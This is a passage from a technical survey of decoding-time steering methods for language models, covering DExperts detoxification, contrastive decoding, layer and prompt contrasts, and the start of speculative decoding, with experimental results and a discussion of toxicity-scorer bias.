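The ratio is closely related to FUDGE's classifier. If the two small models perfectly described the harmless and the toxic comments on one website, then by Bayes' rule the ratio for a token would equal the factor by which that token changes the odds that the finished comment is harmless. DExperts at λ = 1 multiplies the token's weight by this factor, while FUDGE multiplies it by the probability that the finished comment is harmless. The methods differ most when a text looks harmless so far. If a token cuts the odds from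 99 to 9.9, the probability of a harmless text only falls from 0.99 to 0.91, so FUDGE would reduce that token's weight by 8% and DExperts would reduce it by 90%, relative to a token that leaves the odds unchanged.

DExperts therefore reacts to faint early signs, but even with perfect experts it does not sample from the base model's distribution restricted to harmless texts, as FUDGE does with a perfect classifier. It samples from whatever distribution the formula produces, and the user chooses λ by looking at the results.

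### Why both models learn from the same domain

Liu and colleagues trained both small models on online comments, whereas the base model generates general web text. Comments are shorter and more opinionated than most web pages, and they often address another reader. Adding only the expert would make the output more like comments in all these ways. An anti-expert trained on the same source learns these traits too, so they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancel. If both models give the word "article" ten times the base model's probability, the ratio is one and the base model's prediction doesn't change.

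Taking the ratio cancels only the tendencies that the expert and anti-expert share. Any systematic difference between the toxic and harmless comments still affects the ratio, including differences unrelated to toxicity.

### Cutting the candidate list first

When all exponents are positive, a token that is improbable under every model stays improbable in the product, but this is no longer guaranteed when we divide by the anti-expert's probability. Suppose the vocabulary in the example also contains a stray symbol, to which the base model and the expert each give a probability of 0.0001 and the anti-expert gives 0.000001. All three probabilities are low, but the expert's is 100 times the anti-expert's. At λ = 2, the symbol's base probability is therefore multiplied by 10,000, and the symbol ends up with a probability of about 24%. This can happen to many tokens in a vocabulary of tens of thousands,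 and the models' estimates are least reliable for rare tokens.

Liu and colleagues therefore truncate before they combine. They keep only the tokens that top-k or nucleus sampling would keep under the base model alone, set all other logits to minus infinity, add the steering term and sample without truncating again. In the example, a nucleus of 0.9 keeps "her" and "his". If they truncated after combining, the nucleus would instead contain "his" and the symbol.

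As a result, DExperts can produce only tokens that the base model could have produced under nucleus sampling. If the base model's nucleus contains only one token, steering has no effect, however toxic that token is.

### Detoxifying GPT-2

The main experiment steered GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, away from toxic text. The expert and anti-expert were copies of GPT-2, in one of three sizes, trained on comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. The experiment used λ = 2.

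The prompts were 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Each method generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, and Perspective, Jigsaw's automatic classifier, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The second column below shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. A larger GPT-2 model measured the continuations' perplexity. PPLM ran on only 1,000 prompts because it was so slow.

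| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word triples | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.6 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.6 | 0.86 | not reported |
| Domain pretraining | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.2 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.0 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
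| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.0 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.2 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.125 | 0.307 | 32.5 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.4 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

DExperts cut the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 0.520 to about 0.12, but raised perplexity to between 32 and 38. Both probabilities look high because they cover 25 attempts. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, 0.520 would correspond to 2.9% per continuation and 0.128 to 0.5%.

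The row for the expert alone supports the argument about shared domains. A model tuned on 1.4 million harmless comments was almost as likely to produce toxic text as unsteered GPT-2, and was less fluent. Most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the two small models. The smallest pair steered at least as well as the largest, though with higher perplexity, and only doubled the generation time.

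Domain pretraining here means training the base model further on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. It adds no computation at generation time but reduced toxicity much less than DExperts did. GeDi came closer to DExperts on toxicity, but its text was much less fluent. Liu and colleagues conclude that multiplying by language models' probabilities directly works better than first converting them into class probabilities. The experiment doesn't isolate that difference, because GeDi ran with its own released models, a very high exponent of 30 and a repetition penalty.

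The anti-expert-only version uses the base model as the expert, so the logits are (1 + λ)z − λz⁻. It is useful when nobody has collected harmless examples. In the example with "her" and "his", it gives "his" a probability of only 0.73 at λ = 2, where the full method gives 0.97. It also isolates toxicity less well, because the base model writes web text and the anti-expert writes comments, so the subtraction penalises everything typical of comments. In the experiment this version still beat GeDi on toxicity, but perplexity doubled and the text became noticeably more repetitive.

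The anti-expert needs little data. With about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the full set, and about three minutes of fine-tuning, DExperts roughly matched GeDi's toxicity level. More data improved the results further. A developer with a particular definition of harmful language could therefore build a custom anti-expert from a few hundred examples.

Human judges also found DExperts less toxic. Three crowd workers compared each of 960 pairs of continuations, and against every alternative they rated DExperts less toxic more often than more toxic. They found it as fluent as unsteered GPT-2 and called it less toxic 10% more often than the reverse. Most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless even without steering, which helps explain why this margin is small compared with the automatic scores.

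### Dependence on one toxicity scorer

GeDi's average maximum toxicity is 0.363 in this table and 0.242 in the one by Deng and Raffel, though its perplexity is 60.0 in both, probably because Jigsaw had retrained Perspective in the meantime. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the roughly 99,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and found that the number classed as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. For example, the newer version no longer classed the name of the football club Semen Padang as toxic. When they rescored the published outputs of six systems, the positions of domain pretraining and a newer method shifted, but the relative positions of DExperts, GeDi, PPLM and unsteered GPT-2 barely changed, so the ranking of DExperts above GeDi is more reliable than the absolute scores.

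Nobody will be able to repeat the measurement after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and criticises the field for using one tool both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. It names DExperts as an example, but the experts in DExperts learned from human labels. In that experiment, the domain-pretraining baseline used Perspective to select its training text. A weaker form of the criticism does apply, because Jigsaw supplied both the annotated comments and the scorer, so the experts and the scorer may reflect the same notion of toxicity.

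Low scores are also hard to interpret. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied training-data filters, output filters and PPLM to a model with 1.4 billion parameters and asked people to rate the results. Human ratings improved along with the automatic ones, but after strong detoxification most of the texts that Perspective still scored as very toxic were false alarms. Of the texts from their most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Cutting continuations off after 20 tokens causes further false alarms, since it can leave half a word that looks like an insult. The study did not test DExperts, but if its outputs follow the same pattern, part of the remaining 12% is harmless text, and lowering that number would mean suppressing more harmless text.

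### Text by and about minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured that suppression in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They detoxified GPT-2 Medium with domain pretraining, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering, using comments from the same Jigsaw competition, and tested the models on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. Without steering, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as GeDi's steering strength increased. Crowd workers found that the detoxified models went off topic more often after prompts in African-American English.

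Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English mislabel it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear disproportionately often in toxic text.

They did not test DExperts, but its formula does not protect against this. Because the two sets of comments come from the same domain, what they have in common cancels out, but these correlations are a difference between the sets and so remain. If the anti-expert gives "Muslim" three times the expert's probability after some prefix, λ = 2 divides the word's weight by nine, whatever the sentence means. The choice of training data may make this worse. The expert was trained only on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, which excluded any harmless comment in dialect that even one annotator had misjudged.

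Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss in models trained on filtered text, which became worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities. After filtering, Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to continuations of prompts in African-American English than to continuations of prompts in White-aligned English, but human raters found no such gap. An experiment that relies on Perspective alone can therefore both cause this harm and measure it incorrectly.

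### Steering sentiment

For sentiment, Liu and colleagues trained one small model on fewer than 5,000 positive film reviews and the other on fewer than 5,000 negative ones. The same two models can steer text in either direction because a negative λ swaps the expert and the anti-expert. They used λ = 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. Their prompts included neutral ones, which GPT-2 continued positively about half the time, and negative ones, which it continued negatively in all 25 attempts.

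| Method, steering towards positive | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Domain pretraining | 77.2% | 14.2% | 30.5 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| DExperts, large | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

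The positive expert alone continued more negative prompts with positive text than DExperts did, but it tended to steer every text towards films. In DExperts, subtracting the negative expert cancels that tendency, and the base model determines the topic. Subtracting a negative model without adding a positive one barely worked after negative prompts, because most text that isn't negative is neutral.

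The sentiment classifier was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the experts, which may have favoured DExperts. GeDi's models were trained on a different collection, but retraining them on the experts' data made them slightly worse, so the difference in data alone doesn't explain the gap. Human judges preferred DExperts to every alternative for turning negative prompts positive, and found its text more fluent and more on topic. Steering text towards negative sentiment was easier. After positive prompts, judges chose DExperts over GPT-2, CTRL, domain pretraining and PPLM in 62 to 78% of comparisons. GeDi came close on sentiment but was much less fluent.

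Fluency falls smoothly as λ moves away from zero in either direction. Liu and colleagues stopped at 3.2 because beyond that, each gain in sentiment came with a larger loss of fluency. A user can therefore set λ to suit the application, although the method gives no way to find the right value. Changing the sign of λ would also turn a detoxifier into a generator of toxic text, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

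DExperts reports a preliminary trial in which BART, a model that reproduces its input, replaced the base model so that the experts would rewrite sentences. "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment". But a review that praised the food and complained about the staff became "A very nice restaurant", which omits the complaint. The experts receive only the output so far, so they have no information about what to preserve.

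### Tests on later models

*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) tested the anti-expert-only version on models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained the anti-experts on hate speech against several social groups and prompted the models with subtly hateful statements. The table shows results for statements about disabled people, a group absent from the anti-experts' training data. A different classifier, Detoxify, scored 25 continuations per prompt. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

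| Model | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 → 0.65 | 17.3 → 28.2 | 34.4% → 35.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 → 0.25 | 10.7 → 28.7 | 39.3% → 37.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 → 0.35 | 8.6 → 9.9 | 41.7% → 39.7% |

The method carries over to larger models and unseen targets, but its effect and the right steering strength vary widely between them. At λ = 1.8, perplexity reached 69 on GPT-2 XL but only 26 on OPT-6.7B, so Lu and colleagues had to tune λ for each model. They also needed a separate anti-expert for each vocabulary.

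Their alternative, UniDetox, applies the subtraction once. It samples text from GPT-2 XL with a toxic model subtracted, then fine-tunes other models on that text. At the stronger of two training settings, this reduced toxicity more than DExperts on OPT and LLaMA2 and about equally on Falcon, with lower perplexity. It also lowered MMLU scores by four to six points and made the text less varied, so DExperts preserved more of the models' abilities. The comparison did not include the full DExperts method with both experts, which was clearly better on GPT-2.

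DExperts can also be combined with detoxifying training. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) cites an experiment in which applying DExperts to a model that had already received such training lowered the chance of a toxic continuation to 14%, far below what the training achieved alone. The experts need careful training. For a multilingual version, *From One to Many* (2024) had to fine-tune them at a tenth of the original learning rate to keep text quality from dropping, and this slightly weakened the detoxification.

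Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the original experiment on GPT-2 Small with one continuation per prompt. Without steering, 4.2% of continuations reached a toxicity score of 0.5. With DExperts none did, but the text was so repetitive that they lowered λ from 2 to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty. On prompts designed to elicit implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs, 98.5% of continuations stayed below the threshold. This is weak evidence of safety because the scores came from Perspective, which systematically misses implicit hate, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Generation took ten times as long as without steering. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long, so the implementation probably caused much of the delay.

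DExperts remains a standard baseline. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) compares new methods with it on GPT-2 XL and the same three 7-billion-parameter models, all released by 2023. The DExperts formula is now one case of a larger family. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) lets users write their own expressions over models and classifiers, with operations such as taking the minimum of two models' scores. On GPT-2, combining its "union" operator with classifiers reduced toxicity far more than earlier methods did. Liu (2024), in *Decoding-time experts for language model adaptation*, describes proxy-tuning as another application of the same idea, with tuned and untuned models in place of the expert and anti-expert.

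## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weak model to keep text coherent

DExperts needs two models trained on opposite kinds of text. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) showed that two off-the-shelf models of different sizes can also be usefully combined. The method subtracts the small model's log-probabilities from the large one's to improve open-ended generation, such as continuing a story or a news article.

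In 2022, both standard ways of choosing tokens did badly at keeping text coherent. With greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, 71% of the four-token sequences generated by GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) were repeats, as were 40% of GPT-3's. One generated biography of an officer listed medal after medal awarded "for his actions in the Battle of the Bulge". Models give such loops high probability because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. On Wikipedia articles, repetitive output had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −3.20 for the human-written originals.

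Sampling avoids the loops, but one poorly chosen token can change the subject, and every later token builds on it. A sampled continuation of an article about the video game Sonic the Hedgehog turned into an email and then into remarks addressed to a singer. Sampled text from the larger GPT-3 was hardly more coherent than text from GPT-2 XL, scoring 0.57 against 0.56 on an automatic measure of coherence.

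### The score and the threshold

Small models have the same faults as large ones, only more strongly. When both rank a repetition first, the large model is often less certain and leaves some probability for better tokens. Li and colleagues therefore score each token v after prefix x by

score(v | x) = log p_strong(v | x) − log p_weak(v | x).

The sum of the scores along a text is the log of the ratio between its probabilities under the two models. Beam search looks for the text with the highest sum, keeping the five best partial texts at each step. On the Wikipedia articles, the average score per token was 0.21 for repetitive text, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.62 for the originals. Repetitive text no longer scores highest, although the score barely separates human writing from sampled text.

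The score fails badly without a further constraint. Suppose a text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii and should continue with the year 1961. The table's figures for "NetMessage" and the strong model's 0.10 for "1961" come from Li and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Honolulu | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
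| 1961 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| NetMessage | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 40,000 |

The subtraction correctly moves "1961" ahead of the two repetitions, but it also gives the nonsensical "NetMessage" by far the highest score. DExperts had the same problem with the stray symbol.

The opposite failure affects tokens that both models predict easily. The models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The difference between their log-probabilities is only 0.0006, so many bad tokens score higher than "orn".

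One rule repairs both failures. A token stays a candidate only if

p_strong(v | x) ≥ ρ × (the highest probability the strong model gives to any token),

where ρ, the plausibility threshold, is 0.1 in all the main experiments. In the table, a token needs a probability of 0.035, which excludes "NetMessage". After "unic", a rival would need 0.099, but all the other tokens together have only 0.01. In general, once the top token's probability exceeds 10/11, or about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of it and the weak model has no effect. When the strong model is uncertain and its top token has a probability of 0.05, everything above 0.005 remains. Without the threshold, the text was gibberish, and its perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000.

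In DExperts, cutting the candidates first only guards against rare tokens. Here it also has to protect the obvious ones.

### Choosing the weak model

The weak model should make the same mistakes as the strong model, but more often. Li and colleagues used the smallest model from the same family, pairing GPT-2 Small with GPT-2 XL and OPT-125M (125 million parameters) with OPT-13B (13 billion). The text improved as the difference in size between the two models grew. When the same model filled both roles, there was nothing to contrast, and the output was highly repetitive. The two models must share a vocabulary, but they can come from different organisations. For example, GPT-2 Small worked well with GPT-J, which another organisation developed.

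The subtracted model can be too weak. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, lowered the main quality score from about 0.92 to 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that such a model makes too many errors of its own, so subtracting it doesn't isolate the strong model's errors. This may not hold for every n-gram model, since Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, cite later work in which simple n-gram models worked well.

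The weak model's temperature changes which faults the subtraction penalises. A low temperature concentrates the weak model's distribution on its most probable tokens, which are often repetitions. A very high temperature makes the distribution uniform, and the method reverts to searching for the most probable text. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well.

Li and colleagues also shortened the weak model's context to the last token of the prompt plus the text generated so far. The weak model then can't stay on the prompt's topic, so subtracting its scores favours tokens that depend on the prompt. On Wikipedia text, this raised the automatic coherence score from 0.60 to 0.69. Human judges had little preference, choosing the short context in 42% of comparisons and the full one in 40%.

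### News, Wikipedia and stories

In the main experiments, each method generated a 256-token continuation of a passage's first 32 words. Diversity measures how rarely sequences of two to four words repeat. MAUVE compares the whole set of generated texts with human-written ones. Coherence is the similarity between vector representations of the prompt and the continuation. Higher is better for all three. Typical sampling, one of the baselines, keeps tokens that are about as surprising as the average token drawn from the distribution.

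| Method | Diversity, GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia | MAUVE | Coherence | Diversity, OPT-13B on stories | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Typical | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

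Contrastive decoding had the best MAUVE and coherence scores in all three domains, usually with slightly less diversity than nucleus sampling. The coherence score is a crude measure, since greedy text scores higher than sampled text merely because it repeats itself. Stricter truncation also raises the coherence of sampled text. With k = 10, GPT-2 XL reached a coherence of 0.64 on Wikipedia, but its diversity fell to 0.74.

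Human judges preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling and 6.4 times as often as typical sampling. For fluency the ratios were 1.4 and 3.5, although judges preferred nucleus sampling for stories generated with GPT-2 XL. Contrastive decoding did not help with summarisation, where a small model's most probable output is already good and subtracting that model made the summaries worse.

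A month later, *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which needs only one model. Contrastive search takes the five or six most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of 0.4 × probability − 0.6 × similarity, where similarity is measured between the model's internal vector for the candidate and the closest vector among all earlier tokens. The similarity term penalizes tokens that would repeat earlier text.

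Four graders read pairs of continuations by GPT-2 XL and chose the one more likely to be human-written. They picked contrastive search in 65 to 68.5% of cases and contrastive decoding in 29.5 to 33%. Contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE, with 0.91 against 0.78 on Wikipedia, so Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE doesn't reflect human preferences. The study doesn't establish that contrastive search is better in general, because it covers one model and 150 prompts, and Su co-invented contrastive search. But it does undermine MAUVE as evidence for contrastive decoding, which leaves the human comparison with sampling as the stronger support.

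### From a search score to a distribution

Contrastive decoding searches for the text that maximises a score, whereas FUDGE samples from a probability distribution. Li and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring text is the one most clearly attributable to the strong model rather than the weak one. They motivate the score with a theory of conversation in which a good speaker says things that are relevant but that the listener could not have predicted. The score is still not a probability, and beam search returns the same continuation every time for a given prompt.

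Normalising the ratios over the candidates turns the score into a distribution. In the example, "1961" then gets 87%, although the strong model gave it 10%. The strong model's ranking of the candidates affects the result only through the ratio. Sampling this way lowered MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.85 for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, and human judges rated the result less coherent than the text found by search.

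O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the strong model's distribution back in:

q(v | x) ∝ p_strong(v | x) × [p_strong(v | x) / p_weak(v | x)]^λ, over the tokens that pass the threshold.

This is the anti-expert-only form of DExperts, so subtracting a model from itself now leaves its distribution unchanged on those tokens. At λ = 0.5, "1961" gets 38%, "Hawaii" 35% and "Honolulu" 27%. As λ goes to infinity, the rule becomes the original one, which picks the candidate with the highest ratio.

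### Contrastive decoding for reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis used this rule with greedy decoding to solve problems step by step. Their strong models were LLaMA models without instruction tuning, and their weak model had 1.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of LLaMA-65B depended on λ as follows.

| λ | 0 (greedy) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
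| Accuracy | 51.0% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 44.6% |

The second model added about 3% to the computation. With a majority vote over 20 sampled solutions, contrastive decoding raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%. The threshold alone did not help in such votes, so the gain came from the subtraction.

Contrastive decoding left accuracy at about 10% on MATH, a much harder set of problems, and gave no consistent gain on GSM8K unless the model wrote out its reasoning. Factual recall got slightly worse, with accuracy on TriviaQA falling from 72.2% to 69.9%. O'Brien and Lewis also found that the model copied less from the question in its solutions. In a sample of 100 problems, which is too small to explain the gain, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps and misunderstandings together fell from 46 to 41.

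Subtracting a fully trained weak model with 7 billion parameters lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy to 49.9%, while subtracting a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through the same model's training raised accuracy to 57.0%. A model that can already do part of the reasoning makes a poor anti-expert, because subtracting it removes correct steps along with the mistakes.

Chang and colleagues offer an explanation of what the subtraction computes. Suppose a token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. Then z_strong + λ(z_strong − z_weak) is a point further along that line, the logit of a hypothetical larger model. Its size is

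strong size × (strong size / weak size)^λ.

For models with 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and λ = 0.5, this gives about 430 billion parameters. The theorem doesn't cover Li and colleagues' original rule, because its λ is infinite.

Real probabilities level off as models get larger, so extrapolating in a straight line overshoots. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the clues in a question point to "bees". Both models rank that answer highly, but only the strong one also gives some probability to "invertebrates", so the subtraction can put the vaguer answer first. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". The threshold removes such an answer only when the strong model gives it less than a tenth of the probability it gives its top choice.

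Their experiments with Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, fit this account. On a set of science questions, contrastive decoding lowered the perplexity of the correct answers from 8.13 to 7.74. When the prompt also contained the relevant facts, which made the questions easier, perplexity barely changed, from 5.70 to 5.69. Chang and colleagues then retrained the weak model so that the subtraction follows a curve, fitted to several Pythia models, that levels off as models get larger. With the facts in the prompt, this lowered perplexity to 5.02 while using the same amount of compute during generation.

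### Contrasting the layers of one model

Contrastive decoding runs two models at every token. *LightReasoner* (2025) points out that it also needs a large gap in ability between them. Not every model family includes a suitable small model. Other methods get the weak prediction from the strong model itself.

A transformer processes each token in a series of layers, and the step that turns the last layer's vector into logits can also be applied to an earlier layer. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses an early layer's prediction as the weak model. In one example, the correct answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has about the same probability in all layers, while "Olympia" becomes more probable in the later ones, so subtracting an early layer's log-probabilities favours "Olympia". At each token, DoLa picks the early layer whose distribution differs most from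 the final one, and it applies the same threshold of 0.1. Picking the layer at random performed worse than ordinary decoding.

DoLa increased generation time by 1 to 8%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the share of answers both truthful and informative from 34.8% to 49.2% for LLaMA-65B. Much of this gain came from the model answering more often. It replied "I have no comment" to 4.8% of the questions instead of 19.1%, while the share of truthful answers rose only from 50.2% to 54.3%. For LLaMA-33B, the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. On GSM8K, LLaMA-65B's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 54.0%.

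The method needs access to the model's internals, and it did not make a small GPT-2 more factual. A similar method, autocontrastive decoding, made text more diverse and coherent in its developers' tests on GPT-2 but increased the number of false statements.

### Contrasting contexts and prompts

The weak prediction can also come from the same model with a worse prompt. *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) describes several such methods. Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without a supplied document, then subtracts the prediction made without it. If the document names a company's new director but the model learned the old one's name in training, the subtraction makes the old name less likely, because that name is probable even without the document. Instructive decoding subtracts predictions made under a noisy instruction, and a safety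 method called ROSE subtracts those made under a prompt that invites harmful answers.

Classifier-free guidance came to text from image generators, where it makes pictures follow their descriptions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, run a language model with the prompt c and without it, and combine the two predictions for the next token:

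log q(v) = log p(v | c, x) + λ[log p(v | c, x) − log p(v | x)] + constant,

where x is the text generated so far. (Their guidance strength equals 1 + λ.) By Bayes' rule, the bracket measures how much the token v raises the probability that the text belongs to this prompt. The language model thus does the work of FUDGE's classifier, which explains the name. At λ = 0 the rule is ordinary generation from a prompt, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's influence.

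At λ = 0.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on TriviaQA. The share of programming tasks that a small code model solved on the first attempt rose from 11.0% to 11.8% at λ = 0.1, but fell to 8.6% at λ = 1. With 100 attempts per task, every positive value of λ reduced the number of tasks solved because the attempts became more alike.

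Guidance takes two passes through the full model, which doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues compared a guided model with an unguided model twice its size and found no significant difference on five of nine tasks. Each did better on two of the other four. The guided model uses about the same computation as the larger one but less memory.

Replacing the empty prompt with a negative one gives finer control. To make a chatbot answer in a sad tone, for example, the program subtracts predictions made under its default instructions from those made under instructions that ask for sadness. In a blind comparison using the chatbot GPT4All, guided answers at λ = 2 won 75% of votes for following the instructions better. They were also as relevant to the user's question as unguided answers, but relevance declined from λ = 3 upwards.

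### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

O'Brien and Lewis left open whether their gains would hold for larger, tuned models. The one tuned model family they tried, FLAN-T5, improved only from 16.4% to 17.4% on GSM8K. Sanchez and colleagues found that weak guidance raised the GSM8K scores of two instruction-tuned models, with 30 and 65 billion parameters, but strong guidance lowered them.

In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report gains for models trained to reason at length. Their method runs the same model a second time on a context in which placeholders replace the tokens it generated with the most confidence, which makes its predictions vaguer. The method subtracts these vaguer predictions from the original ones only where the model's confidence in the next token is low. On four sets of competition problems, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5 percentage points for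 Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B went from 67.9% to 71.7% on AIME 2025, averaged over eight runs. That set has 30 problems, so the gain is about one problem per run, and Tang and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same set.

Their baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, and the choice of baseline matters. For models that read images, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the reported gains from contrastive decoding to a shift towards greedy decoding. Captions wrongly mentioned fewer objects with contrastive methods than with sampling, but no contrastive method matched greedy decoding. On a separate test of answers about images, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 73.9 with sampling, 80.6 with a method that has no contrastive term, and 83.6 with greedy decoding.

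This objection doesn't apply to O'Brien and Lewis's GSM8K results, which were compared against greedy decoding, or to the 2022 results on open-ended text, where greedy decoding performed worst. But it could explain part of the gains on reasoning models, because subtracting a flatter distribution also sharpens the original. A comparison at lower temperatures would separate the effect of sharpening from that of the contrast itself.

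Some recent work uses the contrast to train models, so that generation doesn't require a second prediction at each step. LightReasoner uses the difference between a strong and a weak model's predictions to train reasoning. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) subtracts the predictions of a model's pretrained version from those of its instruction-tuned version and generates training examples from the result. Other models of any size or architecture can learn from these examples.

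## Speculative decoding: a faster route to the same distribution

FUDGE, DExperts and contrastive decoding all do extra computation at each token to change the base model's output. Speculative decoding also uses a second model, but it speeds up generation without changing the output distribution. A small draft model, with next-token distribution q, proposes upcoming tokens for the large target model, with distribution p, and the resulting text follows p exactly.

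### Why checking several tokens takes as long as producing one

To produce one token, a processor has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the general lower bound as the bytes to be read, including the stored vectors for earlier tokens, divided by memory bandwidth. The arithmetic takes only about 0.016 milliseconds, because each parameter needs about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 16 billion operations in all, and the chip can do 989 trillion per second. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time.

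Once a parameter has reached the chip, applying it to many tokens takes little more time than applying it to one. Given a finished text, a transformer can compute the next-token distribution at every position in one pass. This ability normally goes unused during generation, because the fifth token depends on the fourth, which doesn't exist yet. But given a guess at the next few tokens, the model can check them all in one pass.

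Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, examined each part of such a pass. The speed of the matrix multiplications is limited by how fast the parameters arrive from memory, whether the pass covers one token or five. The vectors stored for earlier tokens take up the same space either way. Large models also run on several chips, which exchange messages so short that their length hardly affects the delay. Dumoulin, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, timed the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. A pass over up to 64 tokens took at most 1.15 times as long as a pass over one.

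### Blockwise parallel decoding

Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018), in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, first used this for greedy decoding. They added output layers to a transformer so that it predicts the next k tokens from a single position. Each round has three steps:

1. Predict the next k tokens at once.
2. Run the model on the prefix plus these guesses, and compare each guess with the model's own top choice at that position.
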